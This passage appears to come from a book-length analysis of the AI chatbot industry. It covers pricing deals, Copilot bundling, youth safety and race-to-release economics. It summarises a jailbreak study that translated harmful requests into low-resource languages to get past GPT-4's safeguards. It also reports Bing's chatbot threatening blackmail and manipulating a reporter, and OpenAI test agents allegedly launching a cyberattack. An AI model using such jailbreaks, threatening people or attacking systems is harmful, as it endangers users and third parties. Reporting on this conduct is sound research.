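Weeks before the California deal, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that its test agents caused a cyberattack in July and that it misled the public about its testing. Supplying Californian agencies won't necessarily soften the state's position, since one part of a government can sue a company while another buys from it. But the case may show whether widespread adoption gives a company political protection.

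The American government helps promote these agreements abroad. On 17 November OpenAI announced a partnership with Chile to bring AI into public administration, train civil servants and help start-ups. The US Department of Commerce supports the partnership through an export programme in which OpenAI is an "anchor partner". Chile's choice of chatbot is therefore partly a matter of relations with Washington, which have little to do with which product would serve its civil servants best.

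### Students and teachers

A contract with a university system can bring an AI developer hundreds of thousands of young adult users at once. In February 2025 California State University agreed to give ChatGPT to more than 460,000 students and 63,000 staff for about $17 million over 18 months. That is roughly $1.80 per person a month, less than a tenth of the price of ChatGPT Plus. In November 2025 OpenAI also released a version for American schoolteachers that is free until June 2027.

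Such offers make access somewhat fairer, since without them students who can afford $20 a month have a better chatbot than their classmates. They also give the developer an endorsement it couldn't get through advertising, because students reasonably assume that their university has checked whatever it hands out. A teacher who has built a year of lessons around a free tool will find it awkward to drop when the free period ends.

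### Copilot and the hidden cheaper plan

A company can also add AI to a product that people already have and leave it to them to opt out. Suppose that out of every 100 subscribers to an office package, 10 would choose to pay extra for an AI assistant, 15 would refuse it and 75 would never decide. If the company asks people to opt in, 10 get the assistant. If it adds the assistant and lets people opt out, 85 get it, even though the subscribers' preferences are the same.

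On 31 October 2024 Microsoft added its assistant, Copilot, to the Australian home plans of Microsoft 365, the package that includes Word, Excel and Outlook. It raised the annual price of the Personal plan from A$109 to A$159, or 45%, and of the Family plan from A$139 to A$179, or 29%. Subscribers with automatic renewal would pay the new price at their next renewal.

Subscribers could keep their old features at the old price by moving to a "Classic" plan. According to *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, a statement by Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, Microsoft did not mention this plan in its two emails to subscribers or its blog post. People found it only if they selected "Cancel subscription" and went on to the next page, where few would look for a way to keep Word.

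The ACCC sued in October 2025, alleging that Microsoft had misled about 2.7 million customers and deliberately hidden the Classic plan. It told the court that hiding the plan had "minimised the number of consumers opting out of AI integration", as quoted in iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*. If all 2.7 million renewed at the higher prices, Microsoft would collect an extra A$108 million to A$135 million a year. Some of them presumably wanted Copilot, so any gain from hiding the alternative would be smaller. The maximum penalty for each breach is A$50 million or three times the benefit, whichever is greater. If the court can't work out the benefit, it uses 30% of turnover over the period in place of the second figure.

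Microsoft soon apologised and offered refunds. According to terms that a customer posted on Microsoft Learn (2025), the company's support site, Personal plan subscribers who switched to Classic by 31 December 2025 would be refunded the price difference since their first renewal after 30 November 2024. Those who did nothing stayed on the more expensive plan and got no refund, so the default still favoured Copilot. Some customers received a link that didn't work, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes to 2.7 million misled users*. The regulator welcomed the apology but said it would still seek penalties.

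Other countries have followed. Italy's competition authority opened an inquiry in June 2026, according to The Munich Eye's *Italian Competition Authority Investigates Microsoft 365 Price Transparency*. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened one in July. Stanciuc's (2026) *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* reports that British customers pay £84.99 a year for the Personal plan with Copilot and £59.99 for Classic, and that Microsoft had stopped offering Classic to new customers. The CMA has made no finding against the company, according to its *Microsoft consumer protection enforcement case*.

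Bundling can be good for customers. Many people who would never have bought Copilot separately may have discovered that they like it, and a single price is simpler than a menu of extras. A visible choice between the two plans would have kept these benefits. It would also have given Microsoft a better idea of how many people wanted the assistant, since a renewal at the higher price shows only that the customer wanted to keep the package.

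### Meta AI in WhatsApp

Meta had a further advantage when it put its chatbot inside WhatsApp, because it also decides which rivals can operate there. In October 2025 it changed WhatsApp's terms for businesses to exclude other companies' general-purpose AI assistants. This left Meta AI as the only such assistant on WhatsApp, according to Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*. Meta said chatbots strained a system it had built for businesses to talk to their customers.

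The European Commission opened an investigation that December and told Meta in February 2026 that it might have to intervene. In March Meta let rivals back in on conditions. European Interest's *European Commission keeps measures over Meta’s antitrust breach* reports that the Commission found access was still restricted, and that the case now also covers an earlier Italian investigation. In June the European Commission (2026) ordered Meta to restore access, saying that the company's conduct appeared to break competition law and could do lasting damage to a growing market. Digital Watch's *EU orders Meta to restore access for AI assistants* reports that Meta had five working days to return to the terms that applied before 15 October 2025 and must keep to them until the Commission makes its final decision.

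The speed of the order makes sense because an ordinary competition case can take years, and by then people who had only ever used Meta AI in WhatsApp might not bother to try anything else. But the order deals only with access for rivals. It doesn't make any of the assistants better for users, and Meta's own assistant still has the advantage of already being in the app.

### Children

Children are the hardest case, because they are worse than adults at judging how a chatbot affects them and have the most years ahead of them as customers. OpenAI doesn't show ads to people it believes are under 18, so it currently loses money on a teenager who uses the free plan. Much of that teenager's commercial value depends on their still being a customer as an adult.

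The best reason to build a product for minors is that they use chatbots anyway. In a 2026 survey cited in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, 67% of Americans aged 9 to 17 had used a chatbot, and 40% mentioned ChatGPT. A company that officially refused to serve minors would still have many of them as users, on settings designed for adults.

Google has gone furthest in offering its chatbot to young children. In May 2025 it told parents that it would open Gemini to children under 13 whose accounts they manage, for help with homework and making up stories. Children would have access unless a parent turned it off. Google said it would not train its models on these children's data, and asked parents to explain to their children that Gemini isn't human.

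Meta has offered teenagers from 13 its general assistant and AI characters with their own personalities. In January 2026 it said it would keep the assistant available to teenagers but suspend their access to the characters until a new version with parental controls was ready. Like Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat, this removed the feature most likely to create attachment. The suspension also came after a scandal over Meta's internal rules, which Reuters revealed in August 2025 had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children.

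On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and features for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI applies them to accounts it knows or suspects belong to teenagers. They include a sensitive-content filter that teenagers can't turn off, reminders to take breaks, and Study mode, which gives hints instead of answers. Parents who link their account to their child's can set Study Hours, during which eligible new chats start in Study mode. OpenAI may also alert these parents if their child seems to be in serious danger. ChatGPT is not supposed to use romantic language with teenagers or encourage emotional dependence.

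Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. On 7 October it rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it for now. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play and generally gave no instructions for suicide or self-harm, but other protections failed, and a few got worse after the launch. *ChatGPT for Teens’ Safety Guardrails Fail to Flag Crises or Limit Engagement* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that ChatGPT still encouraged teenagers to keep chatting and behaved like a friend who is always available. OpenAI disputes the testing, and *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) gives its replies.

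| What the institute found | OpenAI's reply | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| More than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's triggered no alert, even after long talk of suicide, self-harm or eating disorders | Much of the testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours | Repeating the test a day after linking |
| ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that testers thought necessary | Its larger-scale data show more hotline information reaching under-18s | The share of risky conversations that led to a referral |
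| Accounts registered to adults never moved to the teen version, even when testers said they were 13 | It needs several signals and up to two weeks, and adds some protections meanwhile | Using the accounts normally for a month |
| Teenagers can leave Study mode during Study Hours by deleting a prefix | It meant Study Hours to be flexible, after consulting teenagers and education experts | No test: the two disagree about what the control is for |

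OpenAI's first reply may well be right. The institute received alerts on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations and concluded that alerts depend on a long history, but those accounts had also had plenty of time to link. Even so, a parent who links accounts because they are frightened for their child that night needs to know that alerts may not work until the next day.

The reply on crisis referrals is weaker. If 100 teenagers needed a referral and the number who got one rose from 60 to 70, OpenAI would see an improvement, but the institute would still count 30 teenagers who didn't get one. The institute's figures have limits too, because it chose the prompts and decided which ones called for a referral. Its funders include some of the companies whose products it tests, though it says it has full control over what it publishes.

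Students can also bypass study mode by pressing a button labelled "Show me the answer". This turns something like the harmless tutoring chatbot in the Turkish mathematics experiment into the unrestricted one that set students back, and a tired 15-year-old with homework due in the morning has a strong incentive to press it. Locking students into study mode might drive the same teenager to another chatbot, but OpenAI can easily measure how often teenagers press the button and whether those who do learn less.

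### When wide adoption helps

Well-supported chatbot use can help students who have few other resources. The World Bank paper *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) describes a trial in Nigeria in which secondary-school students used Copilot in after-school sessions for six weeks, guided by teachers. Their English improved by 0.23 standard deviations compared with students without the sessions. The extra hours and the teachers' attention must account for some of this, so the result is better evidence for the whole programme than for giving students Copilot alone.

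Gaps between countries are harder to judge from developers' figures. OpenAI reports that lower-adoption countries are catching up, with Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica climbing its rankings fastest in the second quarter of 2026. But a gap can widen even when the country with lower adoption has the faster growth rate. If adoption triples from 2% to 6% in one country and doubles from 20% to 40% in another, the gap grows from 18 percentage points to 34. Men also still account for most use in countries such as Pakistan, Mali and Bangladesh. A programme meant to narrow gaps would have to focus on the people left out, who may first need electricity, cheaper data or reading lessons.

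More than half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly use a language other than English, and the languages whose shares have grown fastest include Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese. Safeguards may not have kept up with this growth. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and by trying several of them got GPT-4 to help with 79% of the requests, compared with under 1% in English. Developers have since replaced that model, and the researchers were trying to defeat its safeguards, which most users never do. The result still gives a government good reason to ask for test scores in its own languages before it signs a deal, because a model that recognises a suicidal teenager writing in English may miss one writing in Burmese.

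People also need a real chance to refuse. An adult in Malta can ignore the free subscription without consequence, but a pupil whose teacher sets homework in a chatbot can't, and neither can a civil servant whose department has rebuilt its procedures around one. Those who choose for such pupils and civil servants therefore need better evidence than an ordinary customer does.

A school system could get that evidence from the rollout by giving the chatbot to a random half of its schools a year before the rest, then testing all the pupils without letting them use it. If each school enters 100 pupils and a tenth of the variation in marks is between schools, about 43 schools in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. Many of the governments now signing national agreements could run such a trial, which is too large for a single school.

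## Competition and release before safety is established

Developers launch new versions every few months, so a school system that spends a year testing a chatbot will get its results after the developer has replaced the model, perhaps several times. Before each launch, developers have to decide how much testing is enough. Another month of tests may reveal a fault, but a rival could launch first in that time.

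### When early release pays

Suppose a company can launch a model now or test it for another month. Launching now earns it an extra *G* but raises the chance of a serious harm by Δ*p*. The harm would cost *H* in total, and the company would pay a share λ of it through lawsuits, fines and lost customers. A company that cares only about money launches early if

*G* > λ × Δ*p* × *H*

Suppose a company would gain $50 million by launching a product now instead of waiting, but launching now raises the chance of causing $10 billion in harm by 2 percentage points. The expected harm is $200 million. If the company has to pay for 10% of any harm, it expects to pay $20 million, which is less than it would gain, so it launches. It would wait only if it had to pay for more than a quarter of the harm. Liability law can raise the company's share, but Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The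 Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that a company can't pay out more than it owns, so liability gives it too little reason to guard against very large harms.

Early release can still be best for users, because they get a better product sooner. If the company's payments go to the people it harms, users bear the other $180 million of expected harm. Suppose 100 million people use the model. If having it a month sooner is worth $3 to each of them, they gain $300 million, or $120 million after subtracting the harm. If it is worth only $1 each, they lose a net $80 million. The company launches in both cases, because its own gains and costs are the same.

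Making the company pay more doesn't always help either. At λ = 50%, it would expect to pay $100 million and would wait, even when an early launch would benefit users. These totals also don't show the heavy losses to a few people, some of whom may never have used the product.

The company also has too little reason to find out how risky its model is. Suppose the 2% is an average, with a 7-in-8 chance that launching early adds 1% to the risk and a 1-in-8 chance that it adds 9%. If tests revealed the 9%, the company would expect to pay $90 million for launching early, so it would wait. Testing is therefore worth 1/8 × ($90 million − $50 million) = $5 million to the company, but it would prevent 1/8 × 9% × $10 billion = $112.5 million of expected harm. If the tests cost $10 million, a company that weighs only its own costs will skip them, even though they are clearly worth doing.

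Competition affects the decision mainly through *G*. If customers would wait for the new model, a month's delay might cost the company $10 million, and it would carry on testing. If a rival is about to launch and take those customers, the delay might cost $50 million, and the company would launch even though the model is no safer.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this pressure, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking more precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1,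 a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, itself included. They all choose the same safety level, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε becomes ε/µ more likely to win, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But if it was going to win anyway, it has added ε to the chance of disaster, which costs it ε/*n* on average. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

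*s* × *e* ÷ µ = 1 ÷ *n*, so *s* = µ ÷ (*e* × *n*)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The paper also works out what happens when each team knows only its own capability and when every team knows the capabilities of all the teams. The formulas give these chances of disaster for µ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
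|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In the model, more enmity between teams raises the risk, and more teams usually do too. Extra teams can reduce the risk when capability matters far more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams cut corners then, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. For example, when µ (the importance of capability relative to corner-cutting) is 4 and *e* (enmity) is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

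Surprisingly, information about the teams' capabilities makes the race in this model more dangerous. A team that learns it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies this result with a later model, in which rivals race harder if they discover they are close but compete less if they discover they are far apart. American AI companies can tell that they are close because they can try each other's products on the day of release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says they are rarely more than a few months apart.

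Armstrong and colleagues assume a single winner and a disaster that ruins everyone. Competition between chatbot companies is much less severe, since a company that launches second can still sell millions of subscriptions. But a chatbot company can survive most of the harm it does to users, so it has less to fear from neglecting safety than the teams in the model do.

### Whether companies can hold back together

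Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, accept that a race can reduce safety but don't think it has to. Being first may be worth less than companies assume, because a later entrant can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Drug companies also race to market, yet they test their products for years. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulators, courts and customers penalise them for failures.

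They treat caution as a collective action problem, in which every company would prefer that all companies be careful, but each expects to do better by rushing. They list five conditions that make cooperation easier and illustrate each with a small example, in which the numbers are one company's profits.

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Company is careful** | 10 | 2 |
| **Company rushes** | 12 | 4 |

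With these numbers the company should rush whatever its rival does. If customers or regulators punish haste, so that rushing past a careful rival earns only 9, the company does best to be careful when it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will be. If it also loses less when the rival rushes, so that the 2 becomes a 3, it need only be half sure. Askell and colleagues call the smaller reward for rushing low advantage, the smaller loss low exposure, and confidence that the rival will be careful high trust. The remaining two conditions are a large shared gain when everyone is careful, which raises the 10, and a large shared loss when everyone rushes, which lowers the 4.

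Company leaders describe their position similarly. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew all his competitors would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why coordination is so difficult.

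In their model, two companies keep improving a technology, and each improvement brings some risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits for good. If a little more progress would raise a company's future profits by 3% and bring a 1% chance of disaster, the company continues. Later, profits grow more slowly and the risk rises, until each company would rather stop if the other does too. If each can see at once when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, both stop by that point. If news of a stop travels slowly, they may race until a disaster happens.

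Better monitoring doesn't always help, though. A company that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first. When trust is moderate, this temptation can break an agreement that would have held with worse monitoring. The agreement becomes workable again once monitoring is good enough.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which fear of coming second makes companies deploy early, however large the potential catastrophe. A shared catastrophe is a weak deterrent because a company that holds back would still suffer it if a rival caused it. This reasoning doesn't apply to ordinary harms to users, since a company can protect its own customers from the harm flattery does by not flattering them.

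### Rivals that compete by being addictive

Competition can also affect what a company builds. *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) models companies that offer free services, earn money from the time people spend on them and choose how addictive to make them. In the model, a more addictive service is worse overall, but each extra minute on it is harder to resist. People therefore prefer to join less addictive services, but once they have joined several, they spend the most time on the most addictive one.

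In the paper's numerical example, a user who spends time *a* on a service with addictiveness *d* gains a value of 1 − e^(*d* − *a*) and loses 0.5 for each unit of time. If a unit is an hour, the model gives these results.

| User's free time | Companies | Addictiveness | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 minutes | 1 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 36 minutes | 2 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 60 minutes | 1 | 0.31 | 0 |
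| 60 minutes | 2 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Whether competition helps users can depend on how much time they have. If a user has 36 minutes to spend, a single company gets all of them without addictive features, so it has no reason to add any. Two companies have to compete for those minutes, which leaves the user worse off. If the user has an hour, a single company makes its service so addictive that the user barely gains from joining. A second company then helps because the user can go elsewhere.

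Competition is therefore most likely to harm people when they have no spare time. This fits companion apps, which compete with games, videos and friends for people's evenings. It applies much less to office work, because a company choosing a coding assistant wants the work done without wasting its employees' time. Ichihashi and Kim also find that if addictive features are expensive enough to build, all the companies would earn more by agreeing to limit them. Charging a price that doesn't depend on time spent removes the incentive to make products addictive, although users don't always end up better off.

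### Bing Chat, February 2023

Microsoft was warned about Bing Chat's behaviour before launching it. In November 2022, while Microsoft was testing an early version in India, someone posted on its support forum that the chatbot, which called itself Sydney, was misbehaving. According to the post, when the user threatened to report it, the chatbot called them "either foolish or hopeless". The tests used an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, but OpenAI's board did not know about them.

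ChatGPT was released at the end of November 2022 and had more than 100 million users within about two months. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft opened Bing Chat to a limited group the next day. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told The Verge that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google "dance".

Within two weeks of its launch, Microsoft's Bing chatbot had threatened to blackmail a philosophy professor and urged a New York Times reporter to leave his wife. Microsoft said long conversations could confuse the model, a fault that short tests are likely to miss. Ten days after the launch, the company limited conversations to five turns, but it later raised the limit to thirty after users complained that the restrictions had made the product useless.

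As far as anyone knows, the episode did little lasting harm, and Microsoft helped contain it by launching to a limited group. But an outsider had described the same behaviour more than two months earlier, and Microsoft could have tested long conversations before a launch meant to embarrass Google.

### GPT-4o, May 2024

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. That July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet the launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. One person involved said the company had "basically failed at the process". OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams but said it had not cut corners.

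OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-4o in August, nearly three months after the launch. The report rated the model a medium risk because of how persuasive its writing was, and the company's rules allowed it to release medium-risk models. The Wall Street Journal later reported that safety staff had worked twenty-hour days on incomplete data, and that an analysis after the launch found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's standards allowed. The Journal's account relied on unnamed sources and is hard to reconcile with the published rating.

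Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI, resigned the same week GPT-4o launched in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The best-documented harm from GPT-4o came from later versions, including the sycophantic update of April 2025. Longer testing before the launch would not have caught that update, which did not yet exist. But the habit of fixing a launch date and fitting the tests around it carried over to the later versions.

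### Shorter tests and late reports in 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model that nearly matched OpenAI's best. Altman welcomed the competition and said OpenAI would "pull up some releases", meaning bring them forward. Chief executives rarely say so openly that a rival has changed their company's timetable.

By April, OpenAI was giving some testers less than a week with its new models, the Financial Times reported. Testers had had six months with GPT-4, and one of them said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work faster. That is a fair answer for anything a computer can check, but automation doesn't speed up the discovery of problems that nobody thought to look for.

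Safety reports, which describe what a developer tested and found, also arrived late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published a short report about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a report, saying it was not a frontier model. In July, xAI launched Grok 4 the day after an earlier version of Grok praised Hitler on X, and did not publish a report until August.

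When a company publishes its report late, customers and researchers can't judge the model in the weeks when people are deciding whether to rely on it, which is when they most need to. The company is also held less responsible for harm (a smaller λ), because it is harder to blame for a risk that nobody outside it knew about. However, a missing report doesn't mean that the company skipped the tests, and no major harm in 2025 clearly resulted from a late one.

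### Grok's image tool, January 2026

Grok's image tool is a clear case of a company releasing a product despite an obvious danger. In August 2025, a reporter at The Verge found that xAI's video generator, which had a "spicy" setting, produced topless clips of Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity. In late December, xAI let anyone on X edit other people's photographs by asking Grok. Google and OpenAI had won many new users that year with image tools, so xAI had good commercial reason to want one.

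Users immediately began asking Grok to undress women and girls. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children. On 9 January xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, so fewer people could abuse it, but those who still could were paying for access. Later that month, after regulators in several countries had stepped in, the company said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

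Nearly all the harm fell on people who had not asked Grok for anything. Leaving X would not have protected many of them, because anyone could still upload their photographs. Competition explains why xAI wanted an image editor, but not why the company left out a safeguard that it was able to add within weeks.

### OpenAI's halts and releases in autumn 2026

OpenAI stopped training its latest models on 25 September 2026, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on American government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that this was its second halt in three months. The first followed a July cyberattack on the start-up Hugging Face by agents OpenAI was testing, and by August the company was moving resources to safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026).

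The small French site Le Recul reports that OpenAI released another model four days after the September halt, and that OpenAI had rated this model "critical" for cybersecurity risk (*OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau*, 2026). *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, as ahead in the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public.

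These two seemingly inconsistent decisions make sense if a company considers how each delay affects revenue. Halting training postpones revenue from a product that doesn't exist yet, whereas holding back a finished model gives up revenue immediately. The release may also have been safe if the finished model had safeguards that the models in training lacked. OpenAI's own rating shows that it at least knew what the model could do.

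At the end of November, Altman and Brockman proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that slowing down makes them fall behind competitors.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Some companies' safety rules depend partly on what their rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the protections a model needs before release. The April 2025 version says that OpenAI may relax these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision publicly and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards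 more protective than the rival's. OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met these conditions.

The reasoning behind such a clause is that a dangerous model adds less risk when people can already get another one. Suppose the first model that helps people make weapons creates a 2% chance of a disaster, and the second raises this to 2.2%. The second company's Δ*p* is 0.2 points instead of 2. In the opening example, its expected payment would fall from $20 million to $2 million, so it would launch much sooner. But if five companies follow the first by reasoning this way, and each adds 0.2 points, the chance of disaster reaches 3%, which is 1.5 times the risk the first company created.

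The argument fails for most of the harms that chatbots do to their own users. If a companion app makes its users feel guilty for leaving, that does not reduce the harm ChatGPT would do by treating other people the same way. A rival's bad behaviour lowers Δ*p* only when both products would contribute to the same disaster.

These clauses might discourage haste if rivals believe them. A company gains less by rushing ahead when it expects competitors to follow at once, which Askell and colleagues call low advantage. But everyone's safeguards could then drop to the level of the least careful developer, which may never have made any promises.

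In February 2026, Anthropic went further and dropped its commitment to pause training unilaterally if a model became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. A 2024 version of the policy had already allowed it to lower the bar if a rival had passed the same point without protections. Under the revised policy, Anthropic promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it was leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace.

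### Whether a developer would slow down alone

In September 2026 Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the only step he committed Anthropic to take on its own was giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. Common limits on the rate of progress would require the cooperation of the other companies and, in some cases, governments. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the documents for Anthropic's share sale as taking the same position, ruling out further slowing unless the rest of the industry joined in.

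A month later, Anthropic did more than it had promised. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as people intend. No specific incident prompted the delay. Rojas reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from building more capable models to safety work. The company will now wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on stronger ones.

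Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in so close a race, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Anthropic could afford the delay more easily than it could have a month before. Eleven days earlier, it had completed the largest share offering on record, which raised $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Its existing products stayed on sale, so the delay did not immediately reduce its revenue.

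Karpf objects to Amodei's September plan because he thinks an industry shouldn't police itself, least of all under the guidance of its leading company. He has a point about coordinated limits, because if everyone slows down equally, the leader stays in front. His objection doesn't apply to the November delay, which gave rivals six weeks to catch up.

Amodei believes that a careful company can also improve its competitors' approach to safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, caution helps a company recruit better staff, which partly makes up for the time it loses by being careful. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier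 Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that Anthropic can only lead this "race to the top" by also speeding up the race to build more powerful AI, and that its idea of the top is still inadequate.

Anthropic's delay is good evidence that a leading company can slow down alone for a few weeks, but it is too recent to show what the company loses by doing so. The delay also concerns extreme risks from a future model, and no company has announced a similar delay because its chatbot made people lonelier or worse at mathematics.

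### The case for gradual release

OpenAI has long argued that releasing models early and in stages is safer than perfecting them in private. It reasons that real users do things no tester would think of, and that staged release gives society time to adapt to each model before a stronger one arrives.

The numbers support the first part of this argument. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation in 100,000. A hundred testers who each hold 100 conversations together have less than a 10% chance of seeing it. If the company then gives the model to 1% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, and each has one conversation, the fault will appear about 120 times in the first week. The company can then withdraw the model before it reaches the other 99%.

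But a staged release only helps if somebody notices those 120 conversations. OpenAI tried its sycophantic update on real users before the full launch, and their behaviour made the update look like a success. A staged release also works badly when harm takes months to appear, as with lost skills, or when a company can't undo it. Luka, for example, could remove Replika's erotic role-play in a day but couldn't undo the attachment users had formed. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that waiting for failures after release is a poor strategy if the first one could be catastrophic.

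Gradual release also requires a company to go slowly while its product is popular, which is when competition makes that hardest. OpenAI released GPT-2, an early text generator, gradually in 2019 because it worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. It released a small version in February and larger ones over the next nine months while watching for misuse. It reported no strong evidence of misuse and then released the full model. Some critics thought the caution was a publicity stunt. OpenAI had little to lose by waiting, since it had no product to sell and no close rival.

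Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI started the race anyway when it released ChatGPT that November, and Claude did not reach the public until March 2023. The delay is probably one reason Claude is still far behind ChatGPT among consumers.

A company can also delay a release under competitive pressure when it knows that a mistake would be permanent. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI twice postponed a model that anyone would be able to download and run, the second time for more safety tests. When Altman announced the second delay, he explained that OpenAI could not take the model back once people had copies. Chinese companies were then releasing popular models of the same kind, one of them that same day. OpenAI released its model on 5 August, less than four weeks after his announcement.

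## Subscriptions, reputation and company structure as protection for users

A company that postpones a release because customers would blame it for a fault protects them out of self-interest. On the most favourable view of the industry, companies do this constantly, and it protects users better than any promise could.

### The case for the market

According to one argument, commercial incentives protect users because people keep paying for a product only if it helps them, and a company whose product does harm damages its reputation and loses customers. Businesses, which supply much of the industry's revenue, test what they buy and drop unreliable products. When customers pay a flat fee, every extra message costs the developer money, so it gains nothing by wasting their time. By this reasoning, a developer that wants to get rich should help people quickly and not try to keep them using the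 product.

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI tells users that its goals "are aligned with yours" because people whom ChatGPT helps will want more from it and may subscribe.

Customers reward better products, and no developer is far enough ahead to ignore quality that customers can see. Mowshowitz partly attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 to users who disliked several Claude models and were impressed by a rival from OpenAI. In June, an Emarketer analyst said that ChatGPT appeared to be losing its early lead to Google and Anthropic (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*).

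### What chatbots are worth to users

Surveys suggest that people get a great deal from chatbots. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for one of seven payments between $1 and $500, chosen at random for each person. The share of people who refuse each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under the curve is the average value they place on keeping the tools for that month. Anyone who accepted would also save the price of their subscription, so the answers measure what people gain beyond what they pay, which economists call consumer surplus.

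In March 2026, users wanted an average of $124.50 to go without AI for a month, though the median was about $11. Multiplying the average by 115 million users and twelve months gives $172 billion a year. By July the total had reached $183 billion, up from $116 billion a year earlier, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the value per user had fallen slightly since March. Collis and Brynjolfsson's first estimate, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), was $97 billion for 2024. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google together earned about $7 billion from generative AI in the United States that year, so on these figures users keep most of the value.

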